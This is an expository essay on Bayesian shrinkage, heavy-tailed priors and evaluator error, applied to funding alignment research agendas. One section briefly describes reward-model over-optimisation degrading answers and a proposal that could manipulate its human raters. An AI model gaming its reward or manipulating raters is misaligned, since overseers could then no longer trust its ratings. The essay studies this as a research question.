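Pericchi and Pérez also show that a funder can reach the same figures by keeping the normal prior and penalising errors more heavily when the true value is far from average. This would be a mistake for a funder trying to maximise expected value, though it might appeal to one whose greatest fear is missing a great agenda. The posterior mean already counts a hit at its full size, so raising the figure because hits matter would count them twice. The reason to use a heavy-tailed prior is a belief that exceptional agendas are more common than a normal prior implies.

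A simpler way to predict Clemente's season was to use what people already knew about him. *Partial exchangeability of the prior via shuffling* quotes Efron and Morris as saying they chose him because he was "an unusually good hitter" and would be a hard test of their method. Baseball fans knew this from earlier seasons, and a prior for established stars would have had a higher mean. A funder with separate evidence about an agenda, such as the research team's earlier successes, should likewise use it to set the prior. But the funder should avoid counting that evidence twice, since the evaluator's estimate may already include the team's record.

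Efron's *Rejoinder* (2010) asks readers to imagine that the 18 averages were cure rates for experimental drugs against a horrible disease. Shrinking "the Clemente of drugs" from .400 to .294 might then seem less desirable. Shrinkage wouldn't change the order of the drugs, so the danger would come from comparing the best one with an existing drug that cured 30% of patients. Doctors would then reject the new drug even though it really cured about 35%.

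### Two meanings of "unfair"

If the prior is right, shrinkage is accurate on average across agendas with a given estimate, but it tends to undervalue agendas that are in fact exceptional. Calling it unfair is therefore justified only as a complaint about those exceptional agendas.

van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, set out both cases for the normal model. The table applies their equations to the health trials, where the formula halves every result.

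| | Average error when the true quality is 4 | Average error when the trial result is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted result | 0 | 2 too high |
| Shrunk result | 2 too low | 0 |

Interventions with a true quality of 4 would have trial results that average 4, and shrinkage would cut that average to 2. An advocate for these interventions could fairly say that shrinkage always works against them. But the government doesn't know which interventions they are. It sees only trial results, and the interventions with a result of 4 have an average true quality of 2. Only about one in 430 of them has a true quality of 4 or more.

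Suppose the government could instead pay for something known to be worth 3. If it took the results of 4 literally, it would turn down the safe option and lose an average of 1 each time. A funder has to act on the estimate, so its figures need to be right on average across projects with the same estimate. If they aren't, there is a mistake in the prior, the assumed errors or the arithmetic. Even a correct calculation underrates the agendas that turn out to be exceptional, so underrating them is not a sign of a mistake.

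No other method can avoid this. Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2015), in *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation*, note that an estimate can be fair in both senses only if it is never wrong. The proof works for any prior, heavy-tailed or not. Let *s* be the funder's final estimate for an agenda with true value *v*.

1. If *s* is right on average for every estimate, the average of *s* × *v* equals the average of *s*².
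2. If *s* is also right on average for every true value, the average of *s* × *v* equals the average of *v*².
3. The average of (*s* − *v*)² is the average of *s*², minus twice the average of *s* × *v*, plus the average of *v*². By the first two steps, this is zero.

So as long as estimates contain errors, a funder whose figures are right on average across agendas with the same estimate will be wrong on average about agendas with some true values. More accurate assessments reduce this error. If the health trials had a quarter of the error variance, the formula would keep 80% of each result, and interventions with a true quality of 4 would average 3.2 after shrinkage instead of 2.

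By this standard, Clemente's treatment wasn't a mistake. The standard predictions for the top four hitters averaged .284, and the players went on to average .286. The normal prior didn't rule out his ability either. A true average of .346 would be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and among 18 players there is about a 15% chance of finding at least one that good. By contrast, a normal prior makes the smallpox campaign practically impossible.

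The posterior mean also needs a correct prior to avoid the optimizer's curse. Efron points out that this assumes, in effect, unlimited relevant past cases, whereas statisticians usually have to estimate the prior from far fewer.

### The thousand agendas again

The formula can fail badly when the prior has the wrong shape, as in the earlier example of 1,000 agendas, one worth 100 and the rest worth nothing. Suppose evaluators' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and one agenda receives an estimate of 100.

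A funder who knows only the mean and variance of the true values might use a normal prior that matches them, with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of about 10. The error variance is 100, so *w* is 10/110, or about 0.09, and the posterior mean is about 9.2, which is more than 90% below the estimate.

This time the formula's answer is wrong on average for agendas with that estimate. A worthless agenda could reach 100 only through an error of ten standard deviations, which has a probability below 10⁻²³. An agenda with an estimate of 100 is therefore almost certainly the valuable one, and its correct posterior mean is almost exactly 100. The luckiest of the worthless agendas will have an estimate of around 32. The formula shrinks this to about 3, but the correct posterior mean is practically zero.

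A funder who checked only the total error might never notice the large error on the one agenda that holds all the value. Over all 1,000 agendas, the expected total squared error is about 100,000 for the unadjusted estimates and about 9,100 after shrinkage. About 8,250 of those 9,100 come from that one agenda.

The valuable agenda would still rank first. But a funder who could instead support a project certain to be worth 10 would choose that project, because 10 is more than 9.2, and so give up 90.

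By contrast, the earlier evaluator also rated 1% of the worthless agendas at 100, so the correct posterior mean for an agenda with that rating was 9.1. Funding all eleven or so of these agendas would yield 100, while spending the same money on eleven safe projects worth 10 each would yield 110. The funder should choose the safe projects, even though that means missing the one agenda worth 100.

The two posterior means, 9.1 and 9.2, are almost the same, and with either one an agenda worth 100 ranks below a project worth 10. The 9.1 is unfair only to the exceptional agenda, but the 9.2 is a mistake. The funder could have spotted it without knowing any true values, because the normal prior implies that an estimate of 100 or more should occur about once in 10²¹ assessments, and in this field one occurs about once in 2,000.

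## What should a funder believe about a very high estimate if only the value is heavy-tailed?

A funder should believe a very high estimate almost entirely, provided that evaluators' errors follow a bell curve of known width. This is the best mathematical argument for hits-based funding, because Bayes' rule barely lowers the highest estimates even when the funder makes no exception for exciting ideas. But the same calculation often shrinks estimates for agendas that look only moderately promising more than a bell-curve prior would.

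### Tweedie's formula

Let *m*(*x*) be the density of all estimates, which measures how common estimates near *x* are across every agenda the funder might assess. (This *m* is a function, unlike the prior mean *m* used earlier.) If errors are normal with variance σ², then

posterior mean = *x* + σ² · d/d*x* log *m*(*x*).

Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) traces this result to a 1956 paper by Herbert Robbins. The last term is the slope of log *m*. At the high end, estimates become rarer as *x* rises, so the slope is negative and the posterior mean is below the estimate. *Tweedie Calculus* (2026) describes the correction as a move towards values where estimates are more common.

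The proof is short.

1. To get *m*(*x*), take each possible true value *v*, multiply its prior density by the density of an error of *x* − *v*, and add up the results.
2. As *x* changes, the slope of the normal error density is the density itself times (*v* − *x*)/σ².
3. The slope of *m*(*x*) is therefore the same sum, with each term multiplied by (*v* − *x*)/σ².
4. Dividing by *m*(*x*) turns this sum into an average over the true values that could lie behind the estimate. So the slope of log *m* equals (posterior mean − *x*)/σ².
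5. Multiplying by σ² and adding *x* gives the formula.

*Tweedie's Formula and Score-Driven Updating* (2026) shows that the posterior mean is finite under any prior, including power laws with α of 1 or less, whose own mean is infinite.

The prior also doesn't appear in the formula, so someone with enough estimates can measure *m* directly without working out the prior. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes geneticists doing this with estimated effects from across the genome. A funder with a few dozen agendas can't do the same at the top of the list, where it matters most, because the slope there depends on how often even higher estimates occur, and the funder has seen none.

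### Why the correction vanishes

Under a power-law prior, the density of true values is proportional to *v* to the power −(α + 1). Far out in the tail, this density hardly changes over a distance of σ, so adding normal errors barely alters it, and *m*(*x*) has almost the same shape as the prior. Log *m*(*x*) is then roughly a constant minus (α + 1) log *x*, and its slope is −(α + 1)/*x*. Putting this into Tweedie's formula gives

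posterior mean ≈ *x* − σ²(α + 1)/*x*.

Kulkarni, DasGupta and Vidakovic (2026), in *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors*, prove this for any prior with a smooth power-law tail. With σ = 1, α = 1.5 and an estimate of 10, the correction is 2.5/10, or 0.25, so the posterior mean is about 9.75. With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior mean would be 5.

The gap widens as estimates rise. The table also includes a double exponential prior with variance 1, which lowers all very high estimates by about the same amount.

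| Estimate | Normal prior | Double exponential prior | Power-law prior, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 8.6 | 9.75 |
| 20 | 10 | 18.6 | 19.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 98.6 | 99.98 |

The two priors give such different answers because they make different explanations of an estimate of 10 most likely. If value and error both follow the standard bell curve, two moderate surprises are much more likely than one enormous one. A value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10, so the best guess is that half the estimate is real value and half is error. If only the value follows the power law, a true value near 10 is only about 300 times rarer than one near 1, while an error of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than an error near 0, so a great agenda with a small error is by far the most likely explanation.

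This nearly removes the optimizer's curse from a long list. Suppose the values of 1,000 agendas follow a power law with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1. The best agenda will typically be worth about 130, while the largest of 1,000 standard normal errors averages only 3.24. The agenda with the top estimate is almost certainly there because of its value, and the funder should mark it down by only about 0.02. If values instead followed a standard bell curve, the top estimate would average about 4.6, and half of that would be luck. Adding more agendas helps the funder when values follow a power law, because the best true value grows much faster than the largest error.

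The funder also doesn't need to know α precisely. For an estimate of 10, the posterior mean is about 9.8 if α is 1.1 and 9.6 if α is 3. The tail doesn't have to be an exact power law either. A lognormal prior with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in log value gives about 9.7. The lognormal prior in the earlier example shrank estimates heavily because the errors there multiplied the true value. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) similarly concludes, for a broad family of heavy-tailed priors, that the protection comes from the heavy tail and doesn't require one particular prior.

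### Ideas at Bing

The best data on this come from internet companies, which test thousands of product changes by showing them to randomly chosen users. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, use Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to illustrate the problem. Their prior is close to the one they had estimated from past Bing experiments, a Student-t distribution with 1.31 degrees of freedom. This distribution looks like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails, and its degrees of freedom are the tail exponent α.

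Most ideas at Bing do almost nothing. The prior's scale parameter, which measures the width of its middle, is 0.003%, while a typical test with 20 million users has a standard error of 0.0224%, so an ordinary result is mostly noise. But there are also huge outliers. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), a draft mainly about how many ideas a firm should test, reports one measured improvement of 1.525%. Even with the largest standard error in the paper's data, that would be about 15 standard errors above zero, far too many for normally distributed sampling error to explain.

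The firm should adopt an idea if its posterior mean exceeds the cost of implementing it. The 2019 paper calculates how large a result's t-statistic (the estimated improvement divided by its standard error) has to be. The last column applies the standard shrinkage formula to the paper's comparison prior, a normal distribution with roughly the same mean and variance as the Bing data.

| Cost of implementing the idea | Lowest t-statistic worth adopting, Student-t prior | Same, normal prior |
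|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Equal to a 0.01% improvement | 2.39 | 1.20 |
| Equal to a 0.05% improvement | 3.61 | 5.69 |

When the cost rises fivefold, from 0.01% to 0.05%, the cutoff under the Student-t prior rises by only half. Results that strong are mostly real, so the firm needs little extra evidence to justify a more expensive change. A firm using the normal prior would require a t-statistic of 5.69 and reject many good ideas.

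Azevedo and colleagues cite evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay too. But Bing, Facebook and eBay are all mature products, and in their 2018 draft they warn against extending the Bing results to very different settings, such as anti-poverty programmes. Alignment research is at least as different. The Bing data show that the mathematics matters in practice, but a funder can't infer α for alignment agendas from them.

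### Moderately promising agendas

The less noticed half of the argument is that switching to a heavy-tailed prior can make a firm reject ideas it used to accept. In the middle row of the table, where the cost is 0.01%, the firm would approve an idea with a t-statistic of 1.20 under the normal prior, but would require 2.39 under the heavy-tailed prior.

The cutoffs also show how much the Student-t prior shrinks each estimate. A t-statistic of 2.39 corresponds to a measured improvement of about 0.054%. Since it is the cutoff for a cost of 0.01%, its posterior mean must be 0.01%, which is less than a fifth of the estimate. At 3.61, the measured improvement is about 0.081% and the posterior mean is 0.05%, which is more than three-fifths of the estimate. Under the normal prior, the posterior mean is about 40% of the estimate in both cases. Between the two cutoffs, the posterior mean under the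 Student-t prior rises faster than the estimate.

This happens because a heavy-tailed distribution can have the same variance as a bell curve while most of its cases are much closer to the centre. A few outliers account for most of the variance. A slightly high estimate therefore probably comes from one of the many ordinary cases, overestimated by chance, while a very high one probably comes from an outlier.

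The 1,000 agendas, of which one is worth 100 and the rest nothing, are an extreme case of the same thing. Suppose again that errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10. An estimate of 50 is halfway between 0 and 100, so the valuable agenda is as likely to produce it as any given worthless one. An agenda with that estimate therefore still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the valuable one, and its posterior mean is 0.1. Each point above 50 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

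| Estimate | Correct posterior mean | Normal prior with the same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 55 | 13 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 96 | 5.5 |
| 100 | almost exactly 100 | 9.2 |

The posterior mean jumps suddenly between estimates of 50 and 60 because no agenda in this example has an intermediate value. With a smoother prior, it would rise more gradually, as it does at Bing. Still, a funder who cites heavy tails to defend its favourite agenda should apply the same prior to the rest of the list. An agenda with an estimate of 50 is worth about a thousandth as much here as one with an estimate of 100, not half as much. A funder who used the normal prior instead of the correct one would wrongly choose the agenda at 50 over a safe project worth 3.

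Heavy tails therefore support spending a lot on a few agendas with extraordinary estimates and being stricter with those that merely look good, not being lenient towards speculative work in general. A funder that wants to back many moderately promising agendas needs some other reason, such as the chance to learn more about them cheaply.

### Shrinking each agenda by a different amount

Statisticians have built priors that behave like this without making the calculation much harder. The best known, the horseshoe, multiplies the normal prior's variance, τ², by λ², where λ is a separate number for each agenda. Each λ is unknown, so it has its own prior, which favours small values but has a power-law tail.

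If λ were known, the funder would use the usual formula and keep a fraction λ²τ²/(λ²τ² + σ²) of the estimate. Because it isn't, the funder averages this fraction over the possible values of λ, weighting each value by how plausible the estimate makes it. A low estimate suggests that λ is small, so the funder shrinks it heavily, but a very high estimate would be almost impossible if λ were small, so the funder shrinks it only a little.

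The horseshoe prior gets its name from the U-shaped distribution of the fraction kept. If τ and σ are equal, there is about a 20% chance, before the funder sees an estimate, that they should keep less than a tenth of it, and the same chance that they should keep more than nine-tenths. If both equal 1, the horseshoe prior shrinks an estimate of 1 to 0.38, compared with 0.5 under the normal prior, but shrinks an estimate of 10 only to 9.8. A Cauchy prior behaves similarly, which is why it cut Clemente's batting average less than standard shrinkage did.

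*A tail of two shrinkage priors*, an introduction to these methods, warns that when the data are weak, a prior's heavy tails can leave the range of plausible values much wider than it needs to be. One remedy is to make the tails normal beyond a chosen width. A funder who did this would again heavily shrink any claim far beyond that width, so choosing the width means deciding how large a hit could plausibly be.

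Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe a simpler method that they developed at Meta. It estimates τ² from past experiments, gives each new experiment a prior variance of (*x*² + τ²)/4, and then applies the standard formula around a mean of zero. The markdown is

4σ²*x*/(*x*² + τ² + 4σ²),

which rises at first and then falls towards zero as *x* grows. With σ and τ equal to 1, it never exceeds 0.9. An estimate of 1 becomes 0.33 and an estimate of 10 becomes 9.6.

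This is a shortcut, because each estimate sets the width of the prior used to shrink it. For extreme estimates, the markdown is about twice what an exact calculation with the corresponding Cauchy prior would give. But the method needs almost no computing, and it did well in a practical test. Meta had run 167 experiments a second time on new samples, so Mudd and colleagues could compare each adjusted estimate with the later result. Standard shrinkage marked the winners down too far and reduced the average error by 12% relative to the unadjusted estimates, while the hybrid method reduced it by 21%.

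In their simulations, standard shrinkage was best when true effects followed a bell curve. When the effects had very heavy tails, it did worse than no shrinkage.

### The errors behind the result

All of these results assume that evaluators' errors are light-tailed and that the funder knows how large those errors usually are.

Bing can defend this assumption because it assigns users to the old or new version at random and averages each result over millions of people, which makes the error close to normal. It can also estimate the size of the error from the data. In the 2018 draft, a measured improvement of 0.1% keeps nearly all of its value if the test had 50 million users, but loses most of it if the test had 5 million.

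Even so, some of Bing's errors weren't normal. Azevedo and colleagues warn that engineering faults can spoil an experiment, for example by making one version of a page load more slowly. A few such faults could produce huge measured effects and make the true effects look heavy-tailed when they aren't, so the researchers discarded every experiment that showed signs of a problem. They also point out that if the distribution of errors is unknown, nobody can infer the distribution of true values from the estimates without further data or assumptions. A funder who sees three enormous estimates on a list of alignment agendas therefore can't tell from the list whether the agendas are that valuable or the estimates are wrong.

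A funder can average over only a few reviewers, not a million users, and it rarely learns how far off they were. In the example of 1,000 agendas, the funder should shrink an estimate of 100 to 75 if the errors have a standard deviation of 25 instead of 10, and to 0.7 if the standard deviation is 50.

When a funder doesn't know how accurate each assessment is, the errors have heavier tails too, because they come from a mixture of bell curves of different widths, as values do under the horseshoe. Suppose nine assessments in ten have errors with a standard deviation of 10, one in ten has errors with a standard deviation of 50, and the funder can't tell which are which. Given the estimate of 100, the expected true value is then about 25.

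## What changes if the evaluators' errors are heavy-tailed too?

If evaluators' errors have a much heavier tail than the values of agendas, a funder should put little trust in the highest estimates. An enormous estimate is then more likely to come from an enormous error than from an enormous value, and past some point a higher estimate can even mean a lower posterior mean. This is the main argument against taking extraordinary estimates almost at face value, and its strength depends on which tail is heavier and by how much.

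### When the prior and the estimate disagree

Because an estimate is the sum of a value and an error, the results for heavy-tailed values and normal errors also hold with the roles swapped. With a Cauchy prior and a standard normal error, a funder should attribute about 9.8 of an estimate of 10 to value and 0.2 to error. With a standard normal prior and a Cauchy error, the funder should attribute only about 0.2 to value.

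The table shows all four combinations. Each distribution is centred on 0 and has a standard deviation of 1, or a scale of 1 if it is a Cauchy.

| Values | Errors | Posterior mean for an estimate of 10 | Posterior mean for an estimate of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 5 | 50 |
| Cauchy | Normal | 9.8 | 99.98 |
| Normal | Cauchy | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | 5 | 50 |

Statisticians call this a conflict between the prior and the data. Philip Dawid worked out in 1973 under what conditions a sufficiently extreme observation stops affecting the posterior, and Anthony O'Hagan took up the related problem of outliers in 1979. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review fifty years of such results in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. With normal distributions, the posterior is a compromise between the prior and the data, which can be odd. In the top row of the table,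 the posterior for an estimate of 10 is centred on 5, five standard deviations from both the prior mean and the estimate. With heavy-tailed distributions, the posterior usually stays close to one of the two, and the other has less influence as the conflict grows.

When the prior and the evaluator's estimate conflict sharply, Bayes' rule gives less weight to the one with the heavier tail. A heavy tail means that a source is sometimes wildly off, so a large error in that source is the more likely explanation for the conflict. Pericchi and Pérez used a Cauchy prior so that their estimate for Clemente would stay close to his own batting average. If they had given the error a Cauchy distribution instead, the estimate would have moved almost all the way back to the group average.

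Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, explain that modellers choose heavy tails to resolve conflicts in favour of the source they find more credible. A funder therefore has to judge an evaluator's credibility on other grounds, and can then use the theory to work out what follows from that judgement.

### Selecting harder and getting nothing

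Thomas and Kwa (2023) reached similar results in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, starting from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. They asked how much value someone gets by accepting only options whose estimate exceeds a threshold *t*, as *t* rises without limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) restates the two main theorems.

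The negative theorem has four conditions:

1. The value and the error are independent.
2. The value has a finite mean.
3. The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. If the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Power laws and lognormal distributions qualify.
4. The error's tail is heavier than the value's by more than a linear factor. Formally, for some *p* above 1, *t* to the power *p*, times the chance that the value exceeds *t*, divided by the chance that the error exceeds *t*, goes to zero.

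As *t* rises, the average value of the accepted options then approaches the average value of all options, so an extremely selective funder does about as well as one who picks at random.

The proof considers three ways an option could pass a threshold of, say, 1,000. First, it could have an ordinary value and an error of about 1,000. A heavy tail is nearly flat at that distance, so an error of 995 is hardly more likely than one of 1,005, and passing the threshold is almost no evidence of whether the value was 5 or −5. Second, the value and error could both be moderately large, but this is much rarer than a single very large error. Third, the value itself could be near 1,000. This is also rare, but each such option would add about 1,000 to the total, so it has to be more than 1,000 times rarer than a large error before its contribution becomes negligible, which is where the linear factor comes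 from.

The positive theorem covers light-tailed errors. Suppose the chance of an error above *t* + 1, divided by the chance of one above *t*, goes to zero as *t* rises, as it does for the normal distribution. If the value is independent of the error, has a finite mean and has no upper limit, the average value of the accepted options grows without limit, whether the value's tail is light or heavy.

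When the tails are equally heavy, the top option's estimate is almost entirely value or almost entirely error, with even odds. In the last row of the table above, where both distributions are Cauchy, an estimate of 100 has a posterior mean of 50, as it does when both are normal. But in the normal case the agenda is worth about 50, whereas in the Cauchy case its true value is within 10 of either 0 or 100 about 94% of the time. A hits-based funder could happily accept that bet, but should know that the agenda has a roughly even chance of being worth almost nothing.

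A commenter objected to the word "catastrophic", since doing as well as a random choice isn't a disaster. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had borrowed it from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network completely loses one skill while learning another. They also show that, if value and error are independent, selection can't do worse than random choice on average, because for any given error, requiring a high total can only favour higher values. A funder could still waste the money it spent on evaluations, and might pay far too much for the winner.

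The theorems describe the limit as the threshold goes to infinity, but results for a list of ordinary length can come close to it. Suppose 1,000 agendas have standard normal values. The top-ranked agenda is worth about 2.3 on average if the evaluators' errors are also standard normal, but about 0.006 if the errors are Cauchy with scale 1.

### How much heavier the errors have to be

The linear factor matters a lot for hits-based funding because it allows errors to have a heavier tail than values without making selection useless. If values and errors follow power laws with tail exponents α and β, the negative theorem applies only when α is greater than β + 1. With α = 1.5, β would have to be below 0.5, but such errors have no finite average, so the evaluator couldn't be called unbiased. For any error with a finite average, β is at least 1, so α would have to be above 2. The venture capital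 data implied an α of 1.2 or 1.3, and the data from Bing implied 1.31, all below 2.

Between these cases, the highest estimates are mostly due to error, but the agendas that receive them are still worth more on average than those with lower estimates. Suppose values follow a power law with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, so that the average agenda is worth 3. Suppose also that errors follow a Cauchy distribution with scale 1 (β = 1).

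| Estimate | Chance that the estimate mostly reflects real value | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 31% | about 33 |
| 10,000 | about 4.5% | about 450 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.5% | about 4,700 |

In the lower rows, multiplying the estimate by 100 makes a real hit about a tenth as likely, but the hit would be 100 times larger, so the posterior mean rises about tenfold. Both sides of the argument are partly right, since the funder should shrink an estimate of a million by more than 99% but still prefer that agenda to one with an estimate of 10,000.

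Funders are therefore in the most danger when value is light-tailed and evaluators' errors are heavy-tailed. A funder who thinks agendas differ only modestly in value should be the most suspicious of an extraordinary estimate.

### Rating alignment plans

Thomas and Kwa apply their result to a plan for using AI systems to do alignment research. In their model, a developer draws random documents and keeps only those that human raters score very highly. The value is a proposal's true quality, and the error is the raters' mistake in scoring it. For the plan to work, the errors must not be heavy-tailed if quality is light-tailed, and their tail must not be much heavier than quality's if quality is heavy-tailed. Since nobody knows whether quality is heavy-tailed, Thomas and Kwa recommend making the errors light-tailed to be safe. They see this as part of a disagreement between the alignment researchers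 John Wentworth, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike about how much easier it is to evaluate alignment proposals than to produce them.

They point out that independence is unrealistic, because complicated plans can have larger effects and also be harder to evaluate, while some excellent work, such as a formal proof, is unusually easy to check. A later reviewer of the post also found the assumption implausible, because a clever enough proposal might manipulate its reader. The usual relationship between rating and quality would then break down completely instead of just getting noisier.

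Even when errors are light-tailed, stricter selection may not keep raising the average value of the selected agendas if the errors depend on the agendas' true values. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, values are standard normal, ordinary agendas (those worth between −1 and 1) receive normal errors with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other agendas receive perfect estimates. A very high estimate almost always belongs to an ordinary agenda, because only those can be overestimated, so the average value of the selected agendas never rises above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because better ordinary agendas need smaller errors to reach a very high estimate.) If errors from the same normal distribution applied to every agenda, stricter selection would keep raising the average. More accurate estimates of the best agendas remove this benefit because those agendas can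 no longer be overestimated.

Some evidence suggests that dependence between error and quality matters in practice. Developers train language models with reward models, which learn to predict how people would rate an answer. Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. If the errors were also independent of quality, pushing harder for high scores should have kept improving the answers. But earlier experiments had found that it eventually made them worse, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to this dependence.

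A grant-maker's problem is milder than the one in the theorems because the grant-maker chooses among dozens or hundreds of proposals, mostly from people who believe in them, rather than among all possible documents. But applicants learn what reviewers like, so some of the selection for persuasive proposals happens before the funder sees them.

### When nobody knows how noisy an assessment is

Even if no evaluator is prone to wild errors, the errors have heavier tails if the funder doesn't know how accurate each assessment is. Eric Neyman works through this case in *How much do you believe your results*, using the government health trials described earlier.

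True quality is again standard normal. Suppose first that half the trials have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and half have errors with a standard deviation of 3, and the reader can't tell which are which. A result of 3 has a posterior mean of about 0.62, but a result of 4 has one of only about 0.53. The higher result is much more likely to come from a noisy trial, and this outweighs the extra point. The posterior mean rises again for still higher results, reaching about 1 for a result of 10, because no trial has errors with a standard deviation above 3.

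Neyman then lets the noise vary more smoothly. The standard deviation of each trial's error follows a lognormal distribution with a median of about 2, and it lies between 1 and 4 in about two-thirds of trials. The posterior mean now peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, then falls and does not rise again. The table extends his calculation and compares it with trials whose noise has a known standard deviation of 2.

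| Trial result | Posterior mean, noise unknown | Posterior mean, noise known to be 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| 2.8 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 4 |

A quality of 0.57 is at about the 72nd percentile, so no result could raise a reader's best guess of an intervention's quality into the top quarter. Of four interventions chosen at random, at least one would probably be better than the one that looks best after 2,000 trials.

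The second column follows from the rule about conflicts. The errors here have a heavier tail than the prior, so an extreme result mainly indicates a bad trial. The remedy is to find out how noisy each trial was. A result of 10 is worth about six times as much if the reader knows its error has a standard deviation of 2.

### The thousand agendas with Cauchy errors

The same thing happens with the 1,000 agendas, one worth 100 and the rest worth nothing, if the evaluator's errors follow a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 10. Half of the errors are then between -10 and 10, so this evaluator isn't obviously worse than the earlier one, whose errors were normal with a standard deviation of 10.

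For an estimate of 100, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The density of a Cauchy error *e* with scale 10 is proportional to 1/(1 + (*e*/10)²).
2. The valuable agenda would need an error of 0 and a worthless one an error of 100. The first is 101 times as likely as the second.
3. There are 999 worthless agendas for each valuable one, so the odds that this is the valuable one are 101 to 999.
4. The probability is 101/1,100, or about 9.2%, and the posterior mean is about 9.2.

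| Estimate | Posterior mean, normal errors | Posterior mean, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 96 | 0.2 |
| 100 | almost exactly 100 | 9.2 |
| 150 | almost exactly 100 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | almost exactly 100 | 0.12 |

The standard formula gives 9.2 for an estimate of 100, which was wrong with normal errors but happens to be right with Cauchy errors. With Cauchy errors, no single estimate can raise the posterior mean above about 9.3, so a funder should choose a project certain to be worth 10, if one is available, over anything on this list.

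A funder who simply picked the top-ranked agenda would do terribly. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will typically be around 4,600, and the chance that it belongs to the valuable agenda is about 1.06 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a random pick. Choosing whichever agenda had an estimate closest to 100 would succeed about one time in ten. With equally uncertain normal errors, the funder could at least keep the ranking, but here the ranking itself is almost useless at the top. (The example exaggerates this, because the funder knows that nothing can be worth more than 100.)

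A second opinion helps a lot, as long as its errors are independent. If another evaluator also puts the agenda at 100, the odds become 101 × 101 to 999 and the posterior mean rises from 9.2 to 91, because two large independent errors would rarely produce the same number. But the funder has to look at both estimates. The average of two independent Cauchy errors has exactly the same distribution as one of them, so if the funder recorded only the average, 100, the posterior mean would still be 9.2.

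### Are evaluators' errors normal?

In a May 2023 comment on Neyman's post, Karthik Tadepalli made two objections. The first was that Neyman's results require quality and noise to vary by similar amounts. If quality is fat-tailed and the best intervention is ten standard deviations above the average, a normal error hardly affects the estimate of its quality. The second was that experimental noise should be normal anyway because of the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent measurements has a nearly normal error if no single measurement can dominate.

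Neyman replied that he had meant uncertainty about the size of the noise. Each error may be normal, but people don't know its standard deviation and have to spread their belief over several possible values. He thought a lognormal distribution over those values was a natural choice and that a power law might also be reasonable. He accepted that researchers can estimate the standard error well in a clean experiment with a representative sample, but thought such conditions were rare.

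Tadepalli answered that the error shrinks as the sample grows, and that he saw no reason for the noisiest trials to be orders of magnitude noisier than the average one. Another commenter, Joshua Blake, asked what would happen if the noise were on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli said that the central limit theorem rules this out and that he didn't know why anyone would transform the results that way.

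Tadepalli is mostly right about large, well-run trials, and Bing's experiments show how well his account can work. But it doesn't describe forecasts of an alignment agenda's value, which rely on only a few reviewers. If those reviewers all wrongly assume that future AI systems will reason in readable text, adding more reviewers who share that assumption won't correct the error.

Blake's question also has a better answer than the one it got. When an evaluator reaches an estimate by multiplying several guesses together, their errors multiply too. The logarithm of the total error is then a sum, and if there are many independent factors, the central limit theorem makes that *logarithm* nearly normal. The error itself is lognormal, which is heavy-tailed. (It also grows with the value of the agenda, which creates a separate problem.)

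Even careful measurement produces more large errors than the normal distribution predicts. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other sciences. He compared repeated measurements of the same quantity and divided their differences by the reported uncertainty. The results fitted heavy-tailed Student-t distributions that were often almost Cauchy. Under a normal distribution, disagreements of five standard deviations occur about once in 1.7 million comparisons, but they were up to 100,000 times more common, or about one in 17. These results illustrate Neyman's point, because reported uncertainties often leave out mistakes and problems that nobody has noticed.

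Errors in human judgement look somewhat lighter-tailed. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* examined over 169,000 estimates and forecasts from 73 datasets and fitted a family of curves in which a shape parameter of 2 gives the normal distribution and 1 gives the double exponential. Most datasets fell between 0.9 and 1.6. Large errors were clearly more common than under a normal distribution, but only shapes below 1 are heavy-tailed in this family, so most datasets were near the border or light-tailed. However, the study measured how far individual judgements were from the consensus, which can't reveal a mistake that everybody shares.

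Errors look worse when forecasts are compared with the truth. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) checked 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts against the actual outcomes. He measured each error as a fraction of the true quantity, and the running average never stabilized because larger and larger errors kept appearing. This measure can become huge when the true quantity is close to zero, but the average error still kept growing when Cooke averaged each panel's forecasts and left out quantities below 0.1.

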